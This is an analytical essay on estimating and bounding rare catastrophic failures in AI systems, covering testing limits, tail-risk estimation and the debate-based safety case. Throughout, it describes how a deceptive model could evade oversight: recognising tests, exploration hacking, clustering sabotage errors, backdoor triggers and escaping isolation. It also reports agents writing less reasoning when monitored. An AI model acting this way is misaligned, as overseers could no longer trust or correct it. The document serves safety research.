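To support a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would take 34 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that no statistical method avoids testing on this scale for life-critical software. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening intervals between failures as programmers remove bugs, would also need far too much testing. The same was true of ruling out common-cause errors among separately written programs.

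In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, partly by a Bayesian argument. Suppose an assessor initially considers all failure rates equally plausible and then sees the system run for a time t0 without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t0 / (t0 + t).

For t = t0 this is one half. An assessor who wants 99 percent confidence in a failure-free year of operation would need to see 99 failure-free years first.

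An assessor with a more favorable prior could reach high confidence sooner, but most of that confidence would come from the prior. For example, someone might give a 50 percent chance that a program is perfect and a 50 percent chance that it fails once in a million runs. After 10,000 clean runs, the probability of perfection rises only to 50.25 percent. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining test results with evidence from good engineering practice and the system's structure would raise the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not by enough.

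Some tests of language models are much cheaper than flight hours. A large developer may be able to afford three billion short answers if a program can grade them. But three billion agent tasks lasting several hours each would be far more expensive, and someone would have to decide in each case whether the agent had done anything dangerous.

### Forecasts from the worst test cases

A test result is usually a pass or a fail, which discards information about how close the system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues instead measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. In most of their experiments, the behavior was one specific harmful answer. They calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to successive words, so they could detect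 a chance of 10^-8 without sampling a hundred million answers.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" predicts p, the elicitation probability of the worst query among n, by assuming that -log p falls as a power of n. Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst of 100 queries has p = 10^-8 and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10^-4. The exponent halves each time n grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10^-2 for 10,000 queries, 10^-1 for 100,000 and about 0.3 for a million. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failure.

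This assumption has some theoretical support. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and the power law corresponds to one of these, the Gumbel distribution. The researchers fit the curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, so a few unusual queries can shift the forecast considerably.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. They forecast the worst-query risk for 90,000 queries from a test of 900, and 86 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the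 queries did so 72 percent of the time.

In another experiment, the unwanted behavior was a misaligned choice, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, and each query was a different set of instructions for the model. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. But the questions were multiple-choice, and Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers might not match its behavior in open-ended situations.

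The method extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. A forecast from a thousand queries to a billion would cover six, and nobody has checked whether the power law holds that far. It may not, since *Escaping Alignment* measured repeated attacks and found that the local exponent kept changing as the range grew. The method also works only if the danger affects the elicitation probabilities of ordinary queries. If only one exact phrase activates a model's backdoor, all other queries may have the same elicitation probabilities as in a clean model, and the forecast would miss the backdoor.

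### Estimating the risk from inside the model

A rare failure may be detectable in a model's internal structure even if it doesn't appear in the model's answers. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a research program for estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one.

ARC imagines an AI engineering assistant and a catastrophe detector, a second network that flags any suggestion that would cause large-scale harm. The goal is to estimate the probability of a flag when project descriptions are drawn from a specified distribution. Suppose the detector flags a suggestion only if its internal representation is too large in 20 particular directions at once, and each of these depends on a feature of the assistant that is active on 1 percent of inputs. The estimated probability of a flag is then (1/100)^20 = 10^-40,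 which is far too small to estimate by sampling.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the features are independent. Suppose one input in a million activates all 20 together, perhaps because the model detects an opportunity to do harm. Each feature can still be active on 1 percent of inputs overall, but the true probability is at least 10^-6, which is 10^34 times the estimate. The features would probably be coordinated in the case that worries ARC most, a model that deliberately causes a catastrophe.

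ARC's simplest procedure therefore keeps track of some of the dependence as it works through the network layer by layer.

1. Describe the inputs by a Gaussian (normal) distribution with a given mean and given covariances, which measure how pairs of values vary together.
2. Calculate the mean and covariances of the first layer's activations, the numbers that it passes to the next layer. Replace their true distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariances.
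3. Repeat this for every layer of the assistant and the detector. The estimate is the probability that the last distribution gives to a flag.

Each replacement discards any dependence that covariances do not capture. In one of ARC's examples, the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h of the input. The second layer computes h again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the true probability of a 1 is 100 percent. But h is too complicated for the procedure to model, so it treats the two results as independent coin tosses and estimates the probability at 50 percent. ARC considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, partly for this reason, and expects that a better method would have to model all the layers together.

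No efficient method is likely to be accurate for every network, because the general problem is at least NP-hard, which puts it among problems with no known fast solution. ARC hopes that an estimator can still do well enough by using the same information that shaped the model. It illustrates this with logical formulas made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Random truth values satisfy each clause with probability 7/8, so 100 independent clauses would all hold with probability (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 × 10^-6. This estimate is correct on average for randomly chosen formulas, but it could be far too low for a formula that someone chose because it is easy to satisfy. Training also selects a network for its behavior, so an estimator must account for that selection.

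The method also estimates how likely the detector is to raise a flag, not how likely a catastrophe is. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector. If a stronger model can find a harmful action that this system cannot recognize, the estimated risk could be zero while the true risk is high.

### Experiments on rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested early versions of these ideas on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token on inputs drawn at random from a simple distribution. They selected tokens with true probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, measuring these probabilities with 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) samples. Each method could run the model only 2^16 (about 65,000) times, so ordinary sampling would usually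 have found no example.

One group of methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more likely, then corrects for the change. For example, if the new distribution makes failing inputs 100,000 times as common, each failure counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, so 100 failures in 1,000 samples give an estimate of 10^-6. The correction removes the bias, but the method still has to find failing inputs.

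The other group of methods extrapolated from the model's activations. The main one split each of the 2^16 recorded activations into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. Assuming the two parts are independent, this produced 2^32 synthetic activations without running the model again. Both groups did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. ARC remained interested in activation methods because they might work when nobody can find a failing input.

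Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the independence assumption distorts the estimates, mostly upward. They also objected to how Wu and Hilton had evaluated the methods. Some estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring rule could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer could not do this for a real system because its true probabilities are unknown.

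Their own method replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. It scores each activation by how close it comes to producing the rare output, keeps those above a threshold, generates variations of them, and repeats with a higher threshold. If one in ten activations passes each threshold, nine thresholds reach a probability of 10^-9. The number of thresholds needed grows like log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε for the number of ordinary samples.

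This gain depends on having intermediate steps on the way to the failure, which a sharp hidden trigger might not provide. It also depends on realistic variations, but the method draws them from an approximate distribution fitted to the model's activations, and any mismatch affects the estimate. In the experiments, when over- and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was more accurate than the older activation method for the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it for the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate.

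All these comparisons relied on a true value measured from billions of samples. An estimate of 10^-40 cannot be checked this way, so confidence in it would have to come entirely from the theory behind the method.

### Competing with sampling

*Competing with sampling* describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganized its research in 2025 around the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks. The talk *Low probability estimation* states ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which holds that a "mechanistic" algorithm, one that works from a network's structure, can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the long-term plan is to build an estimator of how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate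 is acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate during this training, which could otherwise produce a model whose risk it underestimates.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) establishes the advantage over sampling for one simple kind of network, multilayer perceptrons with random weights. In a multilayer perceptron, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The algorithm reads the weights and estimates the average output over random inputs without running the network. Like ARC's procedure, it tracks a description of the activations from layer to layer, but it can also include higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a Gaussian distribution.

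For a network with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling estimates the average output to within η in time proportional to n^2/η^2. The new algorithm takes time proportional to n/η^2, provided η is at most of order 1/n. With 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. With either method, however, reducing η by a factor of a thousand takes a million times as much computation. The theorem requires η to stay above 1/n^k for some fixed k, so it does not cover negligible estimation error.

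The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its algorithm, using about as much computation as N samples take, sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 percent. With the computation needed for a million samples, that would mean a probability of 10^-8. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues found that the algorithm's advantage over sampling increased as the events became rarer, so the computation required may grow more slowly than 1/ε, but they did not prove such a rate.

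None of this yet applies to a trained model. The algorithm works because the activations of a random network are close to Gaussian, but training can make particular higher-order patterns important. ARC hopes to give the estimator some form of "advice" about which patterns to track, and to update that advice at each step of training. ARC describes the result for random networks as part of the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

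### When tests differ from deployment

A bound on the failure rate holds only for the distribution that the testers sampled or specified. If no input is more than w times as common in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most w times the failure rate on the test distribution. A million tests without a failure and w = 1,000 give a bound of 0.3 percent on the failure rate in use. An attacker who searches for failing inputs can make w very large. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution and did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

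Testers can use a broader distribution, for example by adding noise to the training inputs. ARC also suggests treating a team of testers who search for failures as a random process and estimating the probability that they find one, even if they never do. Neither approach covers an input that the testers cannot produce. For example, a deceptive model might misbehave only when it receives the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve after deployment.

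A model that recognizes a test could also behave well only during the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored.

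The 96 percent figure does not show that suspicion made the model behave better. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect. In those audits, 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed evidence that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

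A model's ability to recognize tests can greatly weaken the evidence from clean tests. Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction r of the occasions it classifies as real use, never misbehaves when it classifies an occasion as a test, and misclassifies a test as real use with probability μ. After N clean tests, the 95 percent bound on r is 3/(μ · N). If μ is 4 percent, this is 75/N, which is 25 times weaker than the usual bound of 3/N. If μ is one in a million, even three billion clean tests rule out only values of r above one in a thousand. The developer chooses N, but μ depends on how well the model recognizes tests and will probably be smaller for more capable models.

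ARC hopes to exploit the mistakes a deceptive model makes in recognizing tests. A model that almost always recognizes them should still have some small probability of misbehaving in one, and a good enough estimator could detect that probability without waiting for the model to misbehave.

Such an estimator would also help against a model that cannot recognize tests. ARC notes that a model usually spends far more time in deployment than in training, so it could misbehave at random and rarely enough to avoid detection. Suppose developers run a million tests, users make a billion requests, and the model misbehaves with probability 5 × 10^-9 each time. The tests have a 0.5 percent chance of exposing the model, but the model has a 99.3 percent chance of misbehaving at least once in deployment.

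## The error budget of a safety case

Tests can at best show that a model's failures are rare. A developer who wants to deploy the model must then argue that rare failures are tolerable in the setting where it will be used. Engineers call such an argument, together with its evidence, a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965.

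*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines a safety case for a model trained by debate. It is the fullest attempt so far to turn an asymptotic guarantee into a claim about one deployment. Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques could support the argument, and they use the sketch mainly to identify the missing evidence.

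The model does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy, the agent, spends a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in an offline data center working on a task that would take people one to two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data center. A second copy answers questions but cannot run code, and it needs a separate argument. The harm Buhl and colleagues examine in detail is research sabotage, such as faked data or false claims in the agent's paper.

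### From "enough resources" to an error rate

AISI uses "asymptotic guarantee" for a proof that a system will meet some specification if training gets enough resources, including human data quality, training time and network capacity. A cipher has one security parameter, λ, but this guarantee depends on several quantities, and Buhl and colleagues do not give a value for any of them. A developer would have to defend four claims.

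1. Training has brought the two debaters to an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither could do much better with a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting past ε, which is somewhat larger than ε′.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this deployment.

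Buhl and colleagues see a major gap in the first claim. Training reinforces only the moves that a model tries, so a model could avoid learning a move by never making it. For example, a debater might never make a strong counterargument it knows because it does not want people to hear it. This is called exploration hacking, and *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) concludes from experiments that sufficiently capable models could fail this way. The safety case needs evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards, and nobody yet knows how to get it. A complete solution might be nearly as hard as alignment itself, because it would mean getting a model to reveal everything it knows that people can verify.

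The second claim compares the system with an imaginary full debate, which explores every argument and counterargument and has a judge decide at the end of each path. Such a debate would be too large to run, but Buhl and colleagues assume that its conclusions would mostly be true. Debate training is supposed to reach nearly the same conclusions with much less work. This had not been proved when the sketch was written. The corrected theorem on prover-estimator debate now establishes it for stable arguments, assuming that the judges' answers are correct. Buhl and colleagues would use trial debates to test whether the judges are right.

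The guarantee gives an error rate rather than negligible error because every stage leaves some error. Training reaches only an approximate equilibrium, and a sample of n examples cannot rule out failures much rarer than 1 in n. More resources reduce both kinds of error, but slowly, and the quadratic resource requirement in the corrected theorem would make a negligible ε′ unattainable. More computation also does not remove the judges' consistent errors.

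### Low stakes and the cost of learning late

The last two claims are meant to show that the deployment can tolerate ε. They rely on the low-stakes assumption that Paul Christiano proposed in 2021, which is that a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. In a high-stakes setting, one or a few decisions can be catastrophic. When the stakes are low, developers can keep training the model on the decisions it faces. If the questions change, the model makes more mistakes for a while, but retraining corrects it before the mistakes do much damage.

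Let ρ be the greatest harm that a single decision can do. (It has nothing to do with the ρ that measures the stability of a debate.) Let k be the delay, in decisions, before retraining takes a decision into account, and let T be the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system would be of order ρk√T. Debate provides an imperfect objective that lets through a fraction ε′ of errors, so Buhl and colleagues give the bound

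O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The table evaluates both terms for k = 10 and ε′ = 0.001, leaving out constant factors and measuring loss in units of ρ.

| Decisions T | k√T | ε′T | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 10^6 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 10^8 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.002 |
| 10^10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.0011 |

The first term is the loss from learning late, and its average per decision tends to zero. The second term grows in proportion to T, so the bound on the average loss never falls below ρε′, however long the system runs. In reinforcement learning terms, the bound on regret is no longer sublinear. The √T rate is a theorem only for convex problems, where every local optimum is a global one. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, so for them the first term is at best a reasonable expectation.

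Low-stakes settings can still be dangerous. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that every large change takes thousands of small steps. That world could still deteriorate badly if people did not understand the steps.

### Counting bad actions

For a single run of the agent, Buhl and colleagues count bad actions instead of keeping a running total of losses. They define Z as the smallest number of individually bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. They also assume that each error is as harmful as it could be, as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it. The fourth claim then holds if the agent is very unlikely to take Z bad actions in one run.

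The developer would estimate Z by threat modeling, in which experts work out how sabotage could succeed. The set-up is supposed to make Z large. A separately trained copy of the model checks the final paper in repeated debates, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes all of them. To succeed at sabotage, the agent would have to write a false paper that fools the checker very reliably, without taking steps that training penalizes.

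Buhl and colleagues do not give values for these quantities. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions and ε is 0.001, so the agent makes one error per run on average. The second column of the table gives the probability of at least Z errors if errors occur independently. The third gives the highest probability consistent with the same average.

| Z | Independent errors | Any pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|
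| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 26% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.36% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10^-7 | 10% |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10^-19 | 5% |

With n actions and independent errors, the probability of at least Z errors is at most (nε)^Z / Z!. If nε stays fixed, this expression is negligible in Z. A developer could therefore start from an unimpressive error rate and still achieve a tiny probability of disaster, provided the deployment is set up so that an attacker needs many separate errors to succeed.

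The result depends heavily on ε as well. At ε = 0.01, a run contains ten errors on average, and the probability of ten or more rises from about one in ten million to 54 percent.

### Errors that arrive together

The first three claims limit the agent's average error rate but not when the errors occur. The average alone gives only Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability of at least Z errors by nε/Z. This gives the table's third column, and an agent can reach the bound exactly. An agent that behaves perfectly in nine runs out of ten and takes ten bad actions in the other still has an overall error rate of 0.001. Over 1,000 runs, it would cause about 100 disasters, while an agent with independent errors at the same rate would have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing any.

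Buhl and colleagues propose to support the fourth claim by calculating the expected number of bad actions. That number justifies only the weaker bound unless the calculation also models how errors cluster. Standard learning theory treats failures as randomly distributed, but AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model might control which cases fail. Such a model could concentrate its errors in a run where ten are enough.

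The developer would need ε = 10^-9, a millionth of the original value, to bring the weaker bound down to 10^-7 for Z = 10. In the worked example for prover-estimator debate, an error that small required an estimator with around 10^35 gates.

Errors can cluster even when the agent does not plan them. Suppose 1 percent of runs involve an unfamiliar kind of task on which the agent errs 5 percent of the time, and its error rate on all other runs is about 0.0005. The average error rate is still about 0.001. An unfamiliar run contains about 50 errors, so a random run has about a 1 percent chance of containing at least ten, almost a hundred thousand times the probability if errors were independent.

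Retraining limits clusters of errors only if it comes soon enough. In an example from *Handling adversarial errors*, a learner receives feedback on a random 1 percent of its decisions. On average, it can make 99 bad decisions before one brings negative feedback, so a bound of ten mistakes allows about 1,000 bad decisions. In the debate sketch, debaters evaluate every action, but retraining happens only every k steps. If k is larger than Z, the agent could complete the sabotage before the first correction.

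An overseer could avoid assumptions about timing by rechecking a random selection of actions before using the paper. If sabotage requires ten bad actions out of 1,000, rechecking half of the actions has about a one in a thousand chance of missing all ten, whatever the agent planned. Reducing this probability to 10^-7 requires about 800 rechecks, or about 140 if sabotage requires 100 bad actions. The same calculation applies to the overseer's spot checks on robust computations, with the robustness threshold in place of Z/n.

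However, each recheck would have to recognize a bad action reliably, and the errors that survive debate training are likely to be ones that debate misses. So the overseer would need a different method, such as repeating an experiment from scratch.

### Harm that the count misses

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so when a task has many correct answers, an agent can do harm without making a countable error. Suppose the agent must choose among several equally sound experiments. It could always choose the one least likely to expose a flaw in another model, and each choice would be defensible. *Unexploitable search*, a follow-up to the sketch, proposes a zero-sum game to prevent this. At the game's equilibrium, the system does not use these choices for its own ends.

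A debate can mislead its audience in a similar way. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a protocol can produce the correct verdict and keep every report accurate without controlling what else the transcript conveys. A debater could select and frame true evidence to influence the judge on other matters.

The count also has to start from zero in each run. With an average of one error per run, ten runs would contain about ten errors, which would be enough for sabotage if the agent could spread its plan across the runs. Resetting the data center is supposed to prevent the agent from doing this. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same model and reason alike. The safety case also needs evidence that the data center is isolated. In the July 2026 incident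 that Faisal describes, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment.

Buhl and colleagues list three threats (sabotage, malicious code and escape) but work through only sabotage. If escape takes a single bad action, Z is 1. On their cautious assumption that every error does the greatest possible harm, an agent with ε = 0.001 and independent errors would escape in 63 percent of runs.

Z can also fall during deployment, because continued training may make the agent more capable and a more capable agent may need fewer actions. An attacker cannot shorten a cipher's key in this way, although the developer does influence Z through the design of the environment. Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that alignment safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy and neglect the rest of a system's life. They compare AI models with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering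 decisions made throughout development, not merely because test flights did not crash. The debate sketch is less vulnerable to this criticism than most, because its main evidence concerns training and its argument extends into deployment. Someone would still have to re-estimate Z as the agent changes.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. This direct evidence about the sabotage threat is mildly reassuring, but it does not measure Z.

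Bowkis and colleagues argue that even research agents with no intention to deceive could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, because human judges would make the same mistakes from paper to paper. Even correct results could together lead to an overconfident conclusion, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

### High-stakes deployment

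The safety case does not extend to high-stakes settings. The fourth claim fails by definition, because Z is very small in those settings. The third fails because online training corrects a mistake only after the model has made it. A model might behave well until the first opportunity that matters, or meet a situation unlike anything in its training. The regret bound also becomes useless. If one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ equals the total value at stake, and the term ρk√T is at least that large from the first decision on.

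Buhl and colleagues suggest two ways to extend the argument, one of which is to apply something like online training to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. The error rate among candidates would stay at ε, and generating many candidates would reduce the loss further. They think this might repair the third claim but would only partly repair the fourth.

How much generating several candidates helps depends on whether they fail independently. If each is bad with probability 0.001, four independent candidates are all bad with probability 10^-12. If the model detects a rare opportunity and makes every candidate bad, the probability stays at 0.001 however many it generates. A person or procedure must also pick a good candidate from the list. If debate is used for this, it may miss the same errors as before.

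They also suggest reusing the evidence for the first two claims. A method for detecting exploration hacking might have to find contexts in which the model would act differently, and developers could use those contexts to make training data that resembles deployment. Buhl and colleagues think a proven error rate of ε should count as considerable evidence that a model is not egregiously misaligned. Human judges may miss severe errors less often than minor ones, in which case the remaining errors would be harmless. That is plausible for honest mistakes, but a model that wanted to cause harm would search for the severe errors that judges do miss.

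The online version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* said more on these ideas would follow soon. None of the six posts in UK AISI's series on debate is devoted to high-stakes settings, and nobody appears to have published a full version of either extension. *Unexploitable search* still starts from settings where individual failures are not catastrophic. In *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, UK AISI also makes it a research priority to study agents that manipulate their training or behave differently once deployed.

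The most relevant progress has come from the debate protocols. Prover-estimator debate limits only the average error, so a model can concentrate its errors on the questions that matter most. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, which covers every question, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other debater does. Where this guarantee applies, a model gains nothing by choosing which questions to fail on, though it could still exploit questions that the judges consistently get wrong.

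### A separate parameter for catastrophe

A bound on expected loss measures ordinary mistakes and catastrophes on the same scale. A system that always loses 1 percent of the achievable value has the same expected loss as one with a 1 percent chance of losing everything. Christiano's 2016 post *Learning with catastrophes* separates ordinary mistakes from catastrophes by describing a learning algorithm with two numbers, the probability that it causes a catastrophe and the total reward it earns if it does not.

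In Christiano's model, an agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of its observations and actions. During training, developers can show any transcript, even an invented one, to an oracle that judges whether it is catastrophic. During a real episode, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript means the algorithm has failed. Christiano assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. A reader of the post noted that this assumption fails if the oracle judges only outcomes and the environment can produce any outcome whatever the agent does. The oracle therefore has to judge whether the agent made a catastrophically bad decision.

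Developers with unlimited queries to the oracle could in principle eliminate catastrophes. Before each episode, they would run the agent in every possible environment, add any catastrophic transcript to its training data with a reward of -1, and repeat until they found no more. This search takes exponential time. Christiano's practical alternative is an adversary, a second model that acts as the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. The agent starts a real episode only after the adversary has failed in N games in a row.

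Developers choose N, but it does not work like λ, because N failed attacks, like N clean tests, show only that the adversary's chance of success is below about 3/N. The real environment may still contain something the adversary cannot produce. Christiano doubted that the method could work on its own. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes an early trial on a text-generation task called "avoid injuries," in which a tool helped human adversaries find failures.

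With separate parameters for ordinary errors and catastrophes, a developer could accept wrong answers in 0.1 percent of cases and still demand a catastrophe probability of 10^-12. In the debate safety case, ε has to cover both, and Z connects the ordinary error rate to the probability of catastrophe.

*Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* builds the second standard into the agent's payoff. In each round the agent picks one of several options. If option i gives a reward R(i) between 0 and 1 and carries a risk C(i) of catastrophe, its net payoff is

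R(i) - C(i)/τ,

where τ is the risk tolerance, which may be as small as 10^-20. At that setting, an option with a catastrophe risk of 10^-20 is never better than a safe option that earns nothing. The post assumes that at least one option is always free of risk.

Using this formula requires knowing C(i), and ordinary testing cannot establish that a risk is as small as 10^-20. The Alignment Research Center's later work on tail risk addresses the same problem. It assumes, much as Christiano did, that developers can run a catastrophe detector during training but cannot practically run it on every output afterward.

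## A tiny probability for a single event

A risk tolerance of 10^-20 is useful only if a probability that small means something for the one system a developer is about to deploy. The cryptographic sense of "negligible" does not apply to a single number, so calling the probability of a one-time failure negligible can only mean that it is small enough to ignore. Whether people should ignore it depends on the stakes and on what the number is a probability of.

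### Four meanings of "one in a million"

A developer who announces that a system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe might mean any of four things.

| What varies | Meaning of "one in a million" | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's coins | At most one in a million sequences of coin tosses lets a false output through | Whether a correct output is safe to act on |
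| Training runs | At most one run of the recipe in a million produces a catastrophic model | Whether this run was the exception |
| Inputs | The system fails catastrophically on at most one case in a million | Whether the decisive case is one of these |
| Nothing (a degree of belief) | The developer is as sure of safety as of not drawing the one black ball from a million | Whether the developer should be that sure |

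Suppose one training recipe produces a harmless model in all but one of a million runs, and in that one run produces a model that causes a catastrophe the first time anyone uses it. A second recipe always produces models that cause a catastrophe with probability one in a million per use. The risk on the first use of a new model is one in a million with either recipe. Over a million uses of that model, the risk is still one in a million with the first recipe but 63 percent with the second. A single realistic test would expose the bad model from the first recipe, if that model could not recognize tests. It would take about three million tests to have a 95 percent chance of finding the fault in a model from the second.

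### Frequency, propensity and belief

Philosophers disagree about whether a single event has a probability. Frequentists define an event's probability as the proportion of cases in a long series in which it happens. Richard von Mises, who developed this view in the early twentieth century, accepted that it gives a single event no probability. An insurer can measure the death rate among forty-year-old men, but von Mises held that "probability of death" means nothing when applied to one of them. By the same reasoning, a system that makes one irreversible decision has no probability of failure.

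We could instead use the failure rate of a class that the system belongs to, but every system belongs to many classes with different failure rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. As an invented example, suppose that companies have deployed 1,000 language models without a catastrophe, that 20 of these were the most capable in the world at the time, and that none could have escaped its monitors. The next model will be the most capable so far and the first that could escape. If n members of a class have not failed, Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, gives the next member a 1/(n + 2) chance of failing. The risk is then 0.1 percent if we count all models, 4.5 percent if we count the most capable ones, and 50 percent if we count only models that could escape, which is the most relevant class but has no earlier members.

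Frequentists can also imagine repeating the deployment many times, but they then have to decide what to hold fixed. If the weights, the inputs and the random numbers used for sampling stay fixed, the system does the same thing every time, and the frequency is 0 or 1. Varying the random numbers gives a different frequency from varying the training run.

Karl Popper proposed in the 1950s that a probability can be a propensity, a physical tendency of a particular set-up. A radium atom has some tendency to decay within the next hour, even if nobody ever observes another atom. This view fits the probabilities in an overseer's coin tosses. It helps less with whether a finished model has a dangerous hidden aim, because that is already settled when training ends, and the remaining uncertainty is about what people know.

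On the third view, a probability is a degree of belief, or credence. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti measured credences by the bets a person would accept. Someone with a credence of one in a million would pay up to a dollar for a ticket that pays a million dollars if the event happens. Credences apply to any event, including one that can happen only once. However, a person's credences can be consistent and still far too optimistic, and mistakes in very small credences are hard to detect. We would need several million forecasts to check whether events that a forecaster rates at one in a million happen that rarely. Bets are also a poor way to measure credence in human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings.

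With one system and no repetition, only two readings of the probability need no further assumptions, the propensity of the overseer's coins and a person's credence. The propensity limits the credence. In the spot checks with σ = 40, people may disagree about how likely the model is to lie and how it would do so. But every way of lying succeeds with probability at most 2^-40, so an average over them is also at most 2^-40, whatever weights a person gives them. Anyone who trusts the coins and the theorem should therefore have a credence of at most 2^-40 that the model will lie and pass.

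The credence that an accepted output is false can be higher. If honest outputs always pass and half of all outputs are honest, an accepted output is false with probability at most about 10^-12. If only one output in a million is honest, this bound rises to about 10^-6.

Failure rates over training runs or inputs justify a credence about a single case only if that case is like a random draw from the same population. This assumption may be reasonable for a training run if the developer did not pick it from several. It is much less reasonable for an irreversible decision, which may be unlike anything in the test set.

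*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough credences by pointing out that the engineers who warned NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers routinely have to get imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgment, and they cannot avoid this when doing nothing is one of the options. The argument works well for a probability of a few percent, but it gives little support to a figure like 10^-12, since no expert's judgment can distinguish 10^-12 from 10^-9.

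### The chance that the argument is wrong

A developer cannot justify such a figure with a proof alone, for reasons that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explained in *Probing the Improbable*. Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva that some critics feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

Let X be the catastrophe and let A be the statement that the safety argument is sound. If X happens, A is either true or false, so P(X) is the sum of P(X and A) and P(X and not A). By the definition of conditional probability, this is

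P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A).

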